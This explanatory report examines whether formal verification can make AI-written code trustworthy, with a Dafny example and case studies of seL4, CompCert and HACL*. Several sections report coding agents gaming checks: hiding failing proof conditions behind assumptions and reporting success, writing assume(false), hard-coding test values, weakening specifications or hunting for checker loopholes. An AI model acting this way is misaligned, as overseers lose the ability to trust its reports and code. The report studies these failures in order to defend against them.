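# Can existing verified software and verification tools support trustworthy AI-written code?

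## What formal verification is, and what trusting AI-written code would require

Formal verification means proving, by machine-checked logic, that a program meets a specification, which is a precise, formal statement of what the program must do or must never do. The proof holds for every input the specification covers, including inputs nobody thought to test. The basic methods date from the late 1960s, and researchers have since applied them to programs as substantial as seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler that translates C into processor instructions. Formal verification stayed uncommon outside research, even among makers of medical devices and aircraft, because the proofs took doctoral-level training and enormous labour, as Kleppmann explained in *Prediction* (2025).

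AI systems now write proofs as well as programs, so many engineers hope to accept AI-written code for high-stakes uses based on a proof, without anyone reading the code. How far today's tools can support this depends on what a proof establishes and what else must be correct for the code to be trustworthy.

Specifications differ in strength. A weak one might require only that the program never reads outside its own memory. A much stronger one might require functional correctness, meaning the program produces exactly the results the specification prescribes. According to seL4's developers, functional correctness also rules out buffer overflows, memory leaks and other common errors in C programs, without a separate proof for each.

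### Testing and proof

A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so even a very large test suite tries almost none of them. A proof can cover them all, just as algebra shows that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1 for every number x, because the derivation doesn't depend on which number x is. For this reason, seL4's developers write that verification can establish the absence of bugs, while testing can only reveal their presence.

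The difference grows when the author of the code can see the tests. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, discusses a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks. He writes that the compiler contains hard-coded values whose only purpose is to satisfy its test suite. Other tests would probably expose that trick, but he argues more broadly that a sufficiently adversarial author can fit its code to any fixed set of tests.

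Tests still have one advantage over proofs, which is that they run the real program on a real machine. A test can therefore expose a faulty compiler or a mistaken specification, while a proof may assume that both are correct. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved in the SPARK language. It reports that standard test data and human review of the specifications caught defects that the proofs had missed.

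### A worked example: the largest element of a list

Suppose a function takes a list a of n whole numbers, a[0] to a[n−1], and returns the largest as its result, m.

The specification has a precondition, which the caller must guarantee, and a postcondition, which the function must guarantee in return. The precondition here is n ≥ 1, since an empty list has no largest element. The postcondition has two parts:

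- m is in the list: for some position k from 0 to n−1, m = a[k];
- no element exceeds m: for every position k from 0 to n−1, a[k] ≤ m.

Without the first part, a function could pass by returning a number bigger than everything in the list. Together, the two parts allow exactly one answer. If m and m′ both satisfied them, both would be in the list, so neither could exceed the other and they would be equal.

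In the notation of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the function and its annotations look like this, with `a.Length` standing for n:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length >= 1
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && m == a[k]
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
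    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && m == a[k]
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    decreases a.Length - i
  {
    if m < a[i] { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The code starts with the first element as its candidate, walks through the rest, and replaces the candidate whenever it meets something larger. The loop is the hard part for a verifier because the number of passes depends on the input. In Dafny's introductory guide, the programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop is reached and after every pass. Here the invariant is that i lies between 1 and n, and that m is the largest of the first i elements. The last two lines of the invariant are the postcondition with i in place of the full length. *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) covers the same problem among many standard algorithms, and shows that replacing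 a constant in the postcondition with a variable is one of several general recipes for finding invariants.

Dafny's tutorial *insertion sort* (2023) explains that a loop invariant must hold at the start, still hold after each pass and imply the desired result at the end. The verifier must also prove termination and memory safety, for five conditions in total.

1. The invariant holds on arrival. At that point i = 1 and m = a[0], so m is trivially the largest of the first one element. The precondition n ≥ 1 supplies i ≤ n.
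2. Each pass preserves the invariant. Assume that m is the largest of the first i elements and that i < n. If a[i] exceeds m, the code makes a[i] the new m, and every earlier element is smaller than it. If a[i] does not exceed m, the old m remains the largest. Either way m is now the largest of the first i + 1 elements, and the code then increases i by one.
3. The invariant gives the postcondition on exit. The loop stops only when i < n is false. Since the invariant also gives i ≤ n, i must equal n, and "largest of the first i elements" becomes "largest of the whole list".
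4. The loop stops. The quantity n − i falls by one on each pass and cannot go below zero.
5. Every access stays inside the list. Position 0 exists because n ≥ 1, and position i exists because the loop body runs only when i < n.

None of this depends on a particular list, so the conclusion holds whether the list has one element or a billion. Suppose the programmer had mistakenly written the loop test as i < n − 1. The faulty function still returns 9 for the list 3, 9, 2, so a test with that list passes, but it returns 3 for the list 3, 2, 9. A test exposes the fault only if the largest element comes last. The verifier finds the fault without any test, because condition 3 fails when the loop can stop at i = n − 1, where the invariant leaves out the last element.

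### Proof assistants, program verifiers and solvers

A program verifier such as Dafny, SPARK or Verus (for the language Rust) can check those five conditions. It turns annotated code into logical formulas and sends them to a solver, a program that decides automatically whether any values can make a formula true. Each formula describes the opposite of what the user wants to prove. For condition 2, the formula describes a situation in which the invariant holds, i is less than n, and the invariant fails after one more pass. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such situation exists, and the condition is proved for every list. Verus accepts a function when the solver z3 returns that result for each of the function's formulas (Philipp, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, 2026). When a formula is satisfiable, the solver can supply an example that anyone can check. A bare "unsatisfiable" gives the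 user nothing to check, so the user has to trust z3 and the program that translates the code into formulas. Both are large programs that developers change often.

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, a person or an AI writes the proof step by step, usually with commands that search for routine parts of the argument. A small component called the kernel then checks every step, including those the search produced, against the rules of the logic. Errors in the search code outside the kernel therefore can't let a false theorem through. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) cites an attempt to find out how small a practical checker could be, which came to fewer than 2,700 lines of code. By October 2026, Lean users could also export a proof to several independent checkers, two of them formally verified, de Moura told Lorica in *When AI Writes the Code,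 Who Proves It Works?* (2026).

Relying on the smaller kernel usually means writing more proof. For the largest-element function, a program verifier typically needs only the annotations shown above. In a proof assistant, the author would normally have to write out the induction over the list, though the search commands may help.

Neither kind of tool removes the need for trust. The trusted base is everything that a proof does not check but that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) calls it the main threat to a verification result's validity. Ringer and colleagues cite a division of it into the formal models of components such as the processor, the components that have no formal model, and the tools that check the proofs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for a branch of cryptography, adds the theorem statement, because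 a misstated theorem can pass the kernel and establish nothing. For the largest-element function, the trusted base therefore contains the precondition and postcondition, Dafny's translation, the solver, the compiler and the machine.

### Why AI authorship raises the stakes

Human programmers also write faulty code, and reviewers miss faults. De Moura recalls Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library that survived two years of code review. AI increases the amount of code to review. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype for proof-based development, starts from the observation that an agent can deliver tens or hundreds of thousands of lines in one sitting, which reviewers end up skimming and approving. The agent usually writes the tests too, so they tend to match its code even if that code isn't what the team wanted.

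A second difference concerns the author's incentives. Developers often train or instruct agents to keep working until a check passes, but code can pass a check without being correct. Philipp cites an industrial case in which a coding agent suppressed failing proof conditions by adding an assumption and then reported success, and an academic project in which a model learned to write `assume(false)`. That line is a verification bypass, a language feature that makes a verifier accept a claim without proof. Anything follows from a falsehood, so after that line the verifier can prove every remaining condition, whatever the code does.

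Kleppmann considers proof writing one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed." Both are thinking mainly of proof assistants with small kernels, and they are right about honest mistakes inside a proof. But an agent can also pass the check without proving what was intended. It can weaken the specification, add an axiom, or hit on a soundness bug, which is an error that lets a checker or solver accept something false. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system in which agents write proofs about the timing of real-time software, therefore doesn't rely on the agent's report or on successful compilation. It runs a separate audit to confirm that the agent left the statement unchanged and proved it.

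### Seven requirements

No standard or paper fully lists what trust in AI-written code would require. The seven requirements below are this report's own synthesis, starting from the trust assumptions listed in *Igloo* (2020), a method for verifying distributed systems; Ringer and colleagues' account of trusted bases and proof maintenance; Philipp's threat model for AI agents; and the two gaps between proof and program that Tolmach and Klaus describe in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). Meeting one requirement cannot make up for failing another.

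1. The program needs a *faithful specification*, one that captures what people wanted from it. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) states the reason compactly: "a proof is only as good as the statement it proves." Dafny's guide has a miniature of the failure. An absolute-value function whose postcondition requires only a result of zero or more still verifies when its body returns 0 for every input.

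2. There must be a *link to the running code*. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, warn about AI systems that read a program in one language and write a model of it in another. The model may omit an error path, and proofs about the model will go through regardless. Compilation is a further step at which the link can break. CompCert closes much of that gap for C: if compilation succeeds and the source program avoids undefined behaviour, the assembly code behaves as the source does, in the summary that Monniaux and Boulmé give in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022). Where this requirement fails, the theorem is true of a program that nobody runs.

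3. *Sound checking* means that the checker accepts no false proof, even from an author who is looking for one. Failure looks exactly like success: a green tick that rests on a hidden `assume`, a smuggled axiom or a solver error. Independent checkers help, because a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone, as slides from Lean (2026) point out. They do not help against an altered theorem statement, which every kernel would check faithfully.

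4. The proof needs *valid assumptions* about hardware and surroundings. The seL4 project publishes its own list. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* names handwritten assembly code, start-up code and cache handling among the places where faults may remain. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) follows the chain down to the physical chip, which needs correct fabrication, correct power and the absence of excessive electromagnetic radiation. Better proofs can shorten the chain, and *Igloo* describes how a verified operating system could take over some of its assumptions. Others, such as the model of what an attacker can do, no proof can discharge. When an assumption fails, a correctly proved program misbehaves because the world did something the model had excluded.

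5. The properties proved, and the share of the system they cover, must have *sufficient scope* for the use. Slides by Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, caution that "verified" does not mean zero bugs and that the seL4 proofs do not cover every configuration of the software. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses a system whose proofs cover only the calls that one particular test program makes to a library, so that another program calling the same library gets no guarantee. Scope can also fall short on the kind of property. An encryption routine may compute exactly the right output while its running time leaks the secret key, and a specification that never mentions time will not exclude that.

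6. Verification needs *affordable cost and upkeep*. Software changes constantly, and Ringer and colleagues note that changes which look unrelated can break existing proofs. De Moura adds that solver-based proofs often break when the solver updates, or when developers reword a specification without changing its meaning. De Moura's own system competes with those tools, but de Moura also created z3 and knows the problem from the inside. The likely failure is a quiet one: a team ships version 2.1 with proofs that hold only for version 2.0, because repairing them would have delayed the release.

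7. Finally there must be *evidence that outsiders accept*. A customer, an insurer or a safety authority was not present when the agent did its work and has to judge by what it left behind. Since nobody can inspect all AI output, *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) argues, trust has to rest on selected evidence that people can examine. Philipp's version is a trust manifest, a file that accompanies each piece of software and lists every bypass, parser and tool that its proof still takes on faith. *The Prover Is the Judge* adds that engineers remain accountable for generated code and must be able to explain it. A project fails here when its proofs are sound but a regulator can neither rerun them nor find a place for them in the rules for approval.

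## Theory: what a checked proof can and cannot guarantee

When a checker accepts a proof, it establishes that a formal statement follows from the rules of a particular logic. The people who rely on the program want to know whether a machine will behave as they intended. Concluding that it will requires several more facts, most of which the proof does not establish.

### From an accepted proof to a working machine

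Suppose a checker accepts a proof that a program meets its specification. Five links connect this acceptance to the behaviour people wanted, and each row of the table starts from the conclusion of the row above. The failure probabilities in the last column are invented for the calculation that follows.

| Link | What follows if it holds | Invented chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | The formal model of the program meets the specification | 0.001% |
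| Correct model of the language | The source code meets it | 0.01% |
| Correct compilation | The machine code meets it | 0.01% |
| Hardware and surroundings as assumed | The running machine meets it | 0.1% |
| Faithful specification | The machine behaves as wanted | 2% |

If all five links hold, the machine behaves as wanted, so a bad outcome needs at least one failed link. Write F₁ to F₅ for the five failures and P for probability, given that the checker has accepted the proof:

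P(bad outcome) ≤ P(F₁ or F₂ or … or F₅) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(F₅)

The second step holds even if the failures are related, because adding the separate chances can only overcount cases where two links fail together. With the invented figures, the sum is 2.121%. A flawless checker would lower it to 2.12%, while halving the chance of an unfaithful specification would lower it to 1.121%. The true risk may be well below the sum, since a compiler bug doesn't affect a program that never triggers it. Engineers rarely have real values for these chances, so the inequality is mostly useful for deciding where to focus effort.

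The first link depends on the consistency of the logic as well as on the checker's code, because a contradictory logic would prove everything. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) starts from a known result about Lean: its logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory remains consistent after adding infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinities so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction there. For many safety properties, consistency is also enough to guarantee that a proved property is true. Suppose Lean proved that a program never writes outside its memory, but the program did so on some input. The opposite could then be proved in Lean by working through that run step by step, so the logic would be inconsistent.

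The second link fails when a proof assumes that a language's data behave more simply than they do. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used testing library Hypothesis, gives the example that some proofs treat floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers calculate with, as real numbers. The sum 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) equals 1 for real numbers but 0 in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, because −10¹⁶ + 1 is rounded to −10¹⁶.

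Verification projects often leave some steps unproved. *SoK* reviews efforts to verify zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run a program and produce a cryptographic proof that they ran it correctly. Most of those efforts prove one property of the machine's equations, leave key components unverified, and rely on an unproved step to extract a formal model from the code.

### The case for optimism

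Kleppmann makes an economic argument. The proof of seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. Kleppmann's "wild guess" is that a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. For most systems, then, the bugs cost less than the proofs would have. Verification pays only when

C < p × L

where C is the cost of the proof, p is the chance of a harmful bug that the proof would have excluded, and L is the loss from that bug. Kleppmann adds that users bear much of L, so developers have even less reason to pay for C.

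AI changes both sides, lowering C by writing the proofs and adding to the code that someone would otherwise have to review by hand. The AI-written C compiler that de Moura discusses cost under $20,000 to produce, and he wrote in February 2026 that no one was formally verifying it.

Kleppmann's other premise is that an unreliable proof author does no harm, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in the lecture notes *Lean*, likewise call Lean a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics because of its small kernel. Kleppmann looks forward to a time when people no longer read AI-written code, just as they don't read compiled machine code.

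Kleppmann doesn't expect bug-free software. The hard part becomes writing the specification, which still takes expertise but far less time than writing a proof by hand. AI could help by translating between English and logic. The translation might lose some subtleties, which Kleppmann considers "a manageable risk".

Making proofs easier to produce would also help with the second and third links of the chain, because a verified compiler and a verified translator from source code to formulas are themselves programs with proofs. But it would do little for the last two links, where someone has to compare a formal text with the world or with a person's wishes.

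### What an unreliable author can still do

An author who keeps searching until a proof passes is more dangerous than an author who makes random mistakes, because the probabilities in the inequality apply only to proofs the checker has accepted.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 programs, 900 of which meet their specifications, and finds proofs for all 900. No genuine proof exists for the other 100, so the checker can accept one of them only through a loophole, such as a soundness bug or an axiom that nobody noticed. If each faulty program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping through by accident, about 0.001% of the accepted programs are faulty. If the agent instead searches for loopholes and gets one faulty program in ten past the same checker, 10 of the 910 accepted programs are faulty, or about 1.1%.

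The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends checking any proof that might be malicious with a stricter tool called comparator. Researchers have found soundness bugs in proof checkers, including one in Lean's kernel in 2026.

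Code can be poor and still have a valid proof, although some engineers call formally verified code "slopless", meaning free of the careless errors common in AI output. For example, the function from the previous section that returns the largest element of a list could compare every element with every other one. That takes about 10¹² comparisons for a list of a million elements, while a single pass takes about 10⁶. Both versions meet the specification, because it doesn't limit running time. If the verifier's settings allow loops that never end, a function that loops forever meets every postcondition, because it never reaches the point where the postcondition would apply. An agent that finds the original program too hard to prove can also write a simpler one and prove that instead, leaving out the complicated parts where bugs are likely.

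Most of these problems have ordinary remedies. A team can write the specification before the agent starts, lock its file, require termination, list every axiom and run the proof through a second checker. These steps restore much of Kleppmann's argument, but they don't ensure that the specification is complete. If it doesn't include a speed requirement, for example, slow code can still pass the check.

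### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than programs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that a powerful AI system should act only through a safeguard with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how actions affect the surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks each output against both. Most of the difficulty then lies in making the model match the world.

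*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) defends the proposal against two critics in particular. Andrew Dickson argues that proofs work on systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson adds that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting state of a human body well enough to use them. Hatfield-Dodds says that the proposal has only moved the problem "around a bit", because someone must still show that the world model matches the world.

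Ammann replies that a model can be useful without being exact. Let R be the set of things that can really happen, M the set that the model allows, and Safe the set of acceptable outcomes. If R lies inside M, and a proof shows that M lies inside Safe, then R lies inside Safe:

R ⊆ M ⊆ Safe

A model of this kind might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting its value. Ammann applies the idea to viruses. Dickson had argued that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann would instead check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and reject any virus that might enter a cell. Because the model is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

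The dispute is about how large M should be. A larger M makes it easier to believe that it contains everything that can really happen, but harder to prove that everything in it is safe. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build models cautious enough to be true and still precise enough to prove anything useful. Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, but expects it to work for well-understood systems such as electrical grids. Ammann also plans to monitor the system while it runs. This is useful even with a proof, because the proof depends on the model being right, and a monitor can raise the alarm when events depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the monitoring, but goes too far in adding that it would be pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee.

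Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Dalrymple proposal, offers a different reply in the same comments. An earlier paper by Omohundro and Max Tegmark discussed DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make dangerous sequences, and Hatfield-Dodds estimated that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that a biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the machine would make only those. This splits a claim about biology into a provable claim about software, a judgement by experts, and an assumption that nobody can tamper with the machine.

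Most AI-written code needs only the software part. People defined the programming language and the processor's instructions in symbols, then built the hardware to follow them, whereas nobody designed human cells to follow a model. Some physical assumptions remain, such as that memory chips keep what the program stored, but unverified programs depend on them too. A program that controls an insulin pump involves both software and biology. A proof can show that the program requests exactly the dose calculated by a formula, but establishing that the formula suits the patient requires medical evidence.

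Hatfield-Dodds makes two further points that are easy to misapply to AI-written code. The first is that even a small neural network, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. That is a serious obstacle to proving how an AI system will behave, but a proof about a program the system wrote doesn't involve the network. The second is that verified tools can't replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves, partly because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by running its answers in a loop. Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to produce verified software, and the second point limits what that software can do for AI safety but leaves open whether the software itself deserves trust.

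### Translating English into logic

The fifth link has its own impossibility theorem. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) study autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language such as Lean. They conclude that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem".

Their main example comes from an imaginary textbook. Its author lists infinitely many polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ, and picks one of them, p. The author defines m as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(m + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

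The algebra is trivial, but r may not exist. If p is 2x₁ − n, the equation has a solution for n = 0 and none for n = 1, so m = 1 and r = ½. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so no number m fits the definition and r is undefined. A faithful translator should refuse the passage. Bastounis and colleagues show how Lean can still accept a careless translation. Lean's operation for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so m becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the proof passes.

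A translator can refuse in the right cases only if it can decide whether m exists. Mathematicians have shown how to turn any program into a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts. When the equation has at least nine unknowns, the question "does m exist?" can therefore encode the question "does this program run forever on at least one input?" No algorithm can answer the second question for every program, even if it is given correct answers to the halting problem (whether a program halts on a given input). Bastounis and colleagues make the question of whether m exists as hard as they like by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of m.

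Their headline claim concerns a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a correct refusal, for every text in this infinite family. "Any computational problem" means any problem that an algorithm can solve by taking a finite number of limits. The halting problem needs one limit. An algorithm can guess that the program runs forever and change the guess if the program halts. The guess is eventually right, although we may not know when it has become right.

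### Whether the theorem matters for software

The theorem rules out a translator that never fails and never abstains. It doesn't show that any particular specification is impossible to translate, and a practical tool can refer uncertain cases to a person.

The hard cases also look unlike most software specifications. Many specifications describe finite data, where a program can usually test whether the thing described exists. The largest element of an empty list doesn't exist, just as the missing number m doesn't, but the precondition n ≥ 1 rules out the empty list, and any reader can check that precondition.

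A more practical danger is that some operations silently return a default value. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 30 − 100 = 0. Suppose a bank's specification uses natural numbers for all amounts and requires only that the new balance equal the old balance minus the withdrawal. A program that pays out 100 from an account holding 30 and records a balance of 0 would meet that specification.

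Bastounis and colleagues distinguish proving a statement that someone has already translated faithfully from translating an entire text, including its arguments. Their criticism of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow concerns the second task. In one estimate, the written paper needs four extra derivatives where the Lean version needs five. They accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct, but the written argument could still contain errors. This matters to mathematicians because they want to learn from the argument, whereas users of a program need the final statement to hold and have little use for an English proof that matches the formal one.

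Even so, nobody can prove that the final statement is faithful to what people meant. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) gives a simpler reason than the impossibility theorem: what people mean in ordinary language is informal, and a formal proof can't show that a specification matches something informal. Someone has to judge whether it does, and the practical question is how well tools can help.

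*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a tool that translates short English descriptions of Java methods into formal assertions. In one example, a method that inserts an element at a valid position in a list should leave the element at that position. A language model proposes several formal versions of this description. One wrongly excludes insertion at the end of the list, and another crashes when the inserted element is null, Java's marker for a missing value. Monty tests the candidates against the code and has a language model compare each one with the English. It then keeps the most likely version that the code satisfies and the most likely version that the code violates, and shows the programmer a concrete case on which they differ, which here is inserting null. The programmer only has to say what should happen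 in that case, without reading any logic.

On one set of tasks, the technique raised the share of returned translations that were correct from 75% to 91.6%, using a fairly small model. However, the experiments used an automatic stand-in for the programmer that already knew the correct specification. Real programmers may be unsure about a particular case or may never have thought about it. The tool also handles single methods and doesn't try to capture what a whole application is for.

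Human review works best when the specification is short, but even a short statement can contain an error or depend on many definitions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot that error quickly. But the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

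Software specifications vary just as widely in how hard they are to review. Any programmer can review the two conditions that define the largest element of a list. The specification for a C compiler may fit in one sentence, that the compiled program behaves as the source program does, but that sentence relies on formal definitions of the whole C language and of the processor.

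## Case reports: verified systems in use

Before AI systems could write long proofs, human experts verified a few programs that now run in cars, web browsers and data centres. Most accounts of these projects come from the people who built the programs, who know the details best but also chose which software to verify.

### The seL4 operating-system kernel

An operating-system kernel has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can crash every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which handles only basic tasks such as isolating programs from one another, sharing out processor time and passing messages. Device drivers, file systems and networking run outside it as ordinary programs. This kept the kernel small. The version verified in 2009 had about 8,700 lines of C, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions.

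The central proof is a refinement proof, which establishes that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. Suppose the specification lets the kernel run any task that is ready, while the C code always takes the first task in a linked list. The proof defines a relation R between states of the specification and states of the C program. Here R holds when the specification's set of ready tasks contains exactly the tasks in the list. Two facts then need proof:

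- R(s₀, t₀) holds, where s₀ is the starting state of the specification and t₀ is the starting state of the C program.
- If R(s, t) holds and the C program moves from t to t′, the specification allows a move from s to some s′ for which R(s′, t′) holds.

Taking the first task in the list satisfies the second condition, because that task is also in the set. A faulty kernel that ran a task no longer in the list would violate that condition. By induction, every run of the code matches a run that the specification allows. The real proof does this in stages, first relating the specification to a detailed design and then relating that design to the C code.

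The team compiles seL4 from C to machine code with GCC, an ordinary compiler that may contain bugs. A separate set of tools then proves that the machine code has the meaning the first proof assumed for the C code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, this works when the compiler optimises only moderately. The group's page *The seL4 verification project* lists the result for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

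To check the specification itself, the team also proved that it enforces integrity (programs can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (they can't learn data without permission). In 2026 the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture used in most smartphones, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. This was the last of the security proofs for AArch64, but users of that version still have to trust the C compiler. The confidentiality proofs also don't cover leaks through timing.

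Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the original correctness proof at 11 person-years. Kleppmann's figure of 20 person-years includes the reusable tools the team built. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, according to the original paper by Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009). The proof therefore took about five times as much work as the code, or nine times counting the tools.

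Heiser writes that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about 1,100 person-years. Dividing it into ten independent modules could reduce this to 110, but Heiser calls that kind of saving "highly optimistic", since the modules' specifications would add up to more than the original. Few parts of seL4 could be verified separately.

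The seL4 proofs cover only one processor core and, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, exclude the hardware that controls which memory a device can reach. In 2024, seL4 Foundation slides listed 18 of 32 configurations as verified. Release 17.0.0, in 2026, fixed security problems in code the proofs don't cover, some of which Anthropic had reported.

seL4 now runs in military systems, in an aircraft communication system and in electric cars that the manufacturer NIO launched in 2024. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited people to break into a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded. One event is weak evidence, since the attackers had limited time. Heiser also admits that building a good system on seL4 takes rare expertise. Most successful projects either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates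 from their university.

### The CompCert C compiler

Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of semantic preservation. If S is the source program and C is the compiled program, the theorem has this form:

If S has no undefined behaviour, every observable behaviour of C is a possible behaviour of S.

An operation has undefined behaviour if the C language prescribes no result for it, as with dividing by zero. A program's observable behaviour is its inputs and outputs and whether it stops, but not its running time.

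CompCert translates a program in a series of passes, each with its own proof. One pass replaces calculations with their results when it can work them out in advance. It might turn the first program below into the second:

```
x = 6;                x = 6;
y = x * 7;            y = 42;
print(y + n);         print(42 + n);
```

The proof compares the two programs as they run.

1. The pass collects facts about each point in the program. After the first line it knows that x is 6, and after the second that y is 42.
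2. Two states match if both programs have reached the same line, their variables have the same values, and the collected facts are true. The starting states match.
3. A lemma establishes that whenever the facts are true, the simplified expression has the same value as the original. Its proof has to cover every operator, using the processor's fixed-size numbers.
4. Each line therefore takes matching states to matching states and prints the same output. By induction, this holds for runs of any length.

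The argument is about the pass itself, so it holds for every program. Tolmach and Klaus describe the method as showing that each construct translates correctly, then extending the result to whole programs. If every pass preserves behaviour, the whole series does too.

Some of CompCert's passes contain unverified code. For example, an unverified program proposes which variables to keep in registers, the processor's few fast storage slots. A verified checker then checks that no two variables need the same register at the same time. If the checker rejects the proposal, compilation stops.

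In their study of CompCert's trusted base, Monniaux and Boulmé examine the parts that the theorem does not cover. These parts include some of the code that turns C text into the compiler's internal form, the code that prints assembly instructions, and the assembler and linker that turn those instructions into a runnable file. Users also have to trust the formal definitions of C and the processor, and the tool that converts the compiler from Rocq into an executable program.

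Leroy's 2009 article *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* reports that CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about three person-years of work and 42,000 lines of Rocq, roughly three-quarters of them proof. AbsInt now sells CompCert, and one customer, MTU Friedrichshafen, used it for software that controls emergency diesel generators in nuclear power plants.

### Project Everest and HACL*

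seL4 and CompCert each replace a whole component that few organisations ever change. Project Everest, which Microsoft Research began in 2016 with Inria and Carnegie Mellon University, aimed instead to replace pieces of the software that secures web traffic. Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues (2026), in *Project Everest*, describe what the team achieved and what it left unfinished.

The project's largest product is HACL\*, a library of cryptographic routines such as encryption, digital signatures and hashing. Its developers wrote the routines in F\*, a language in which the solver Z3 proves most conditions automatically, and then translated them into C. The library's 212,000 lines of F\*, including specifications and proofs, generate 101,000 lines of C. This is about two lines of F\* per line of C, compared with about 23 lines of proof per line of C for seL4.

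The comparison makes HACL\* look somewhat better than it should, because its developers often prove one general routine and generate many specialised versions from it. For example, the encryption standard HPKE allows 24 combinations of algorithms, and a single general proof covers all of them. This saves proof work when a program has many similar variants, but most business software doesn't have them.

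The HACL\* proofs establish memory safety and functional correctness, and also address the timing problem that the seL4 proofs leave open. Suppose a program compares a guess with a secret passcode one character at a time and stops at the first difference. An attacker can measure the delay to learn how many characters were right. HACL\* prevents this by giving secret numbers a special type. The type-checker rejects any code that uses a secret to choose a branch, look up a position in an array or perform a division, because the time these operations take can depend on the secret. The protection applies to the source code, so an ordinary C compiler could still introduce a branch that depends on a secret.

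HACL\* has a larger trusted base than seL4. F\* has no small kernel, so users have to trust its whole checker as well as Z3. They also have to trust KaRaMeL, the unverified program that translates F\* into C. The team has found six bugs in it. Ahman and colleagues defend this choice as pragmatic because relying on solvers and translators let them verify far more code. They also wrote some of the fastest routines in assembly, using a tool called Vale. Users don't have to trust Vale, because any mistake it makes causes the proof to fail.

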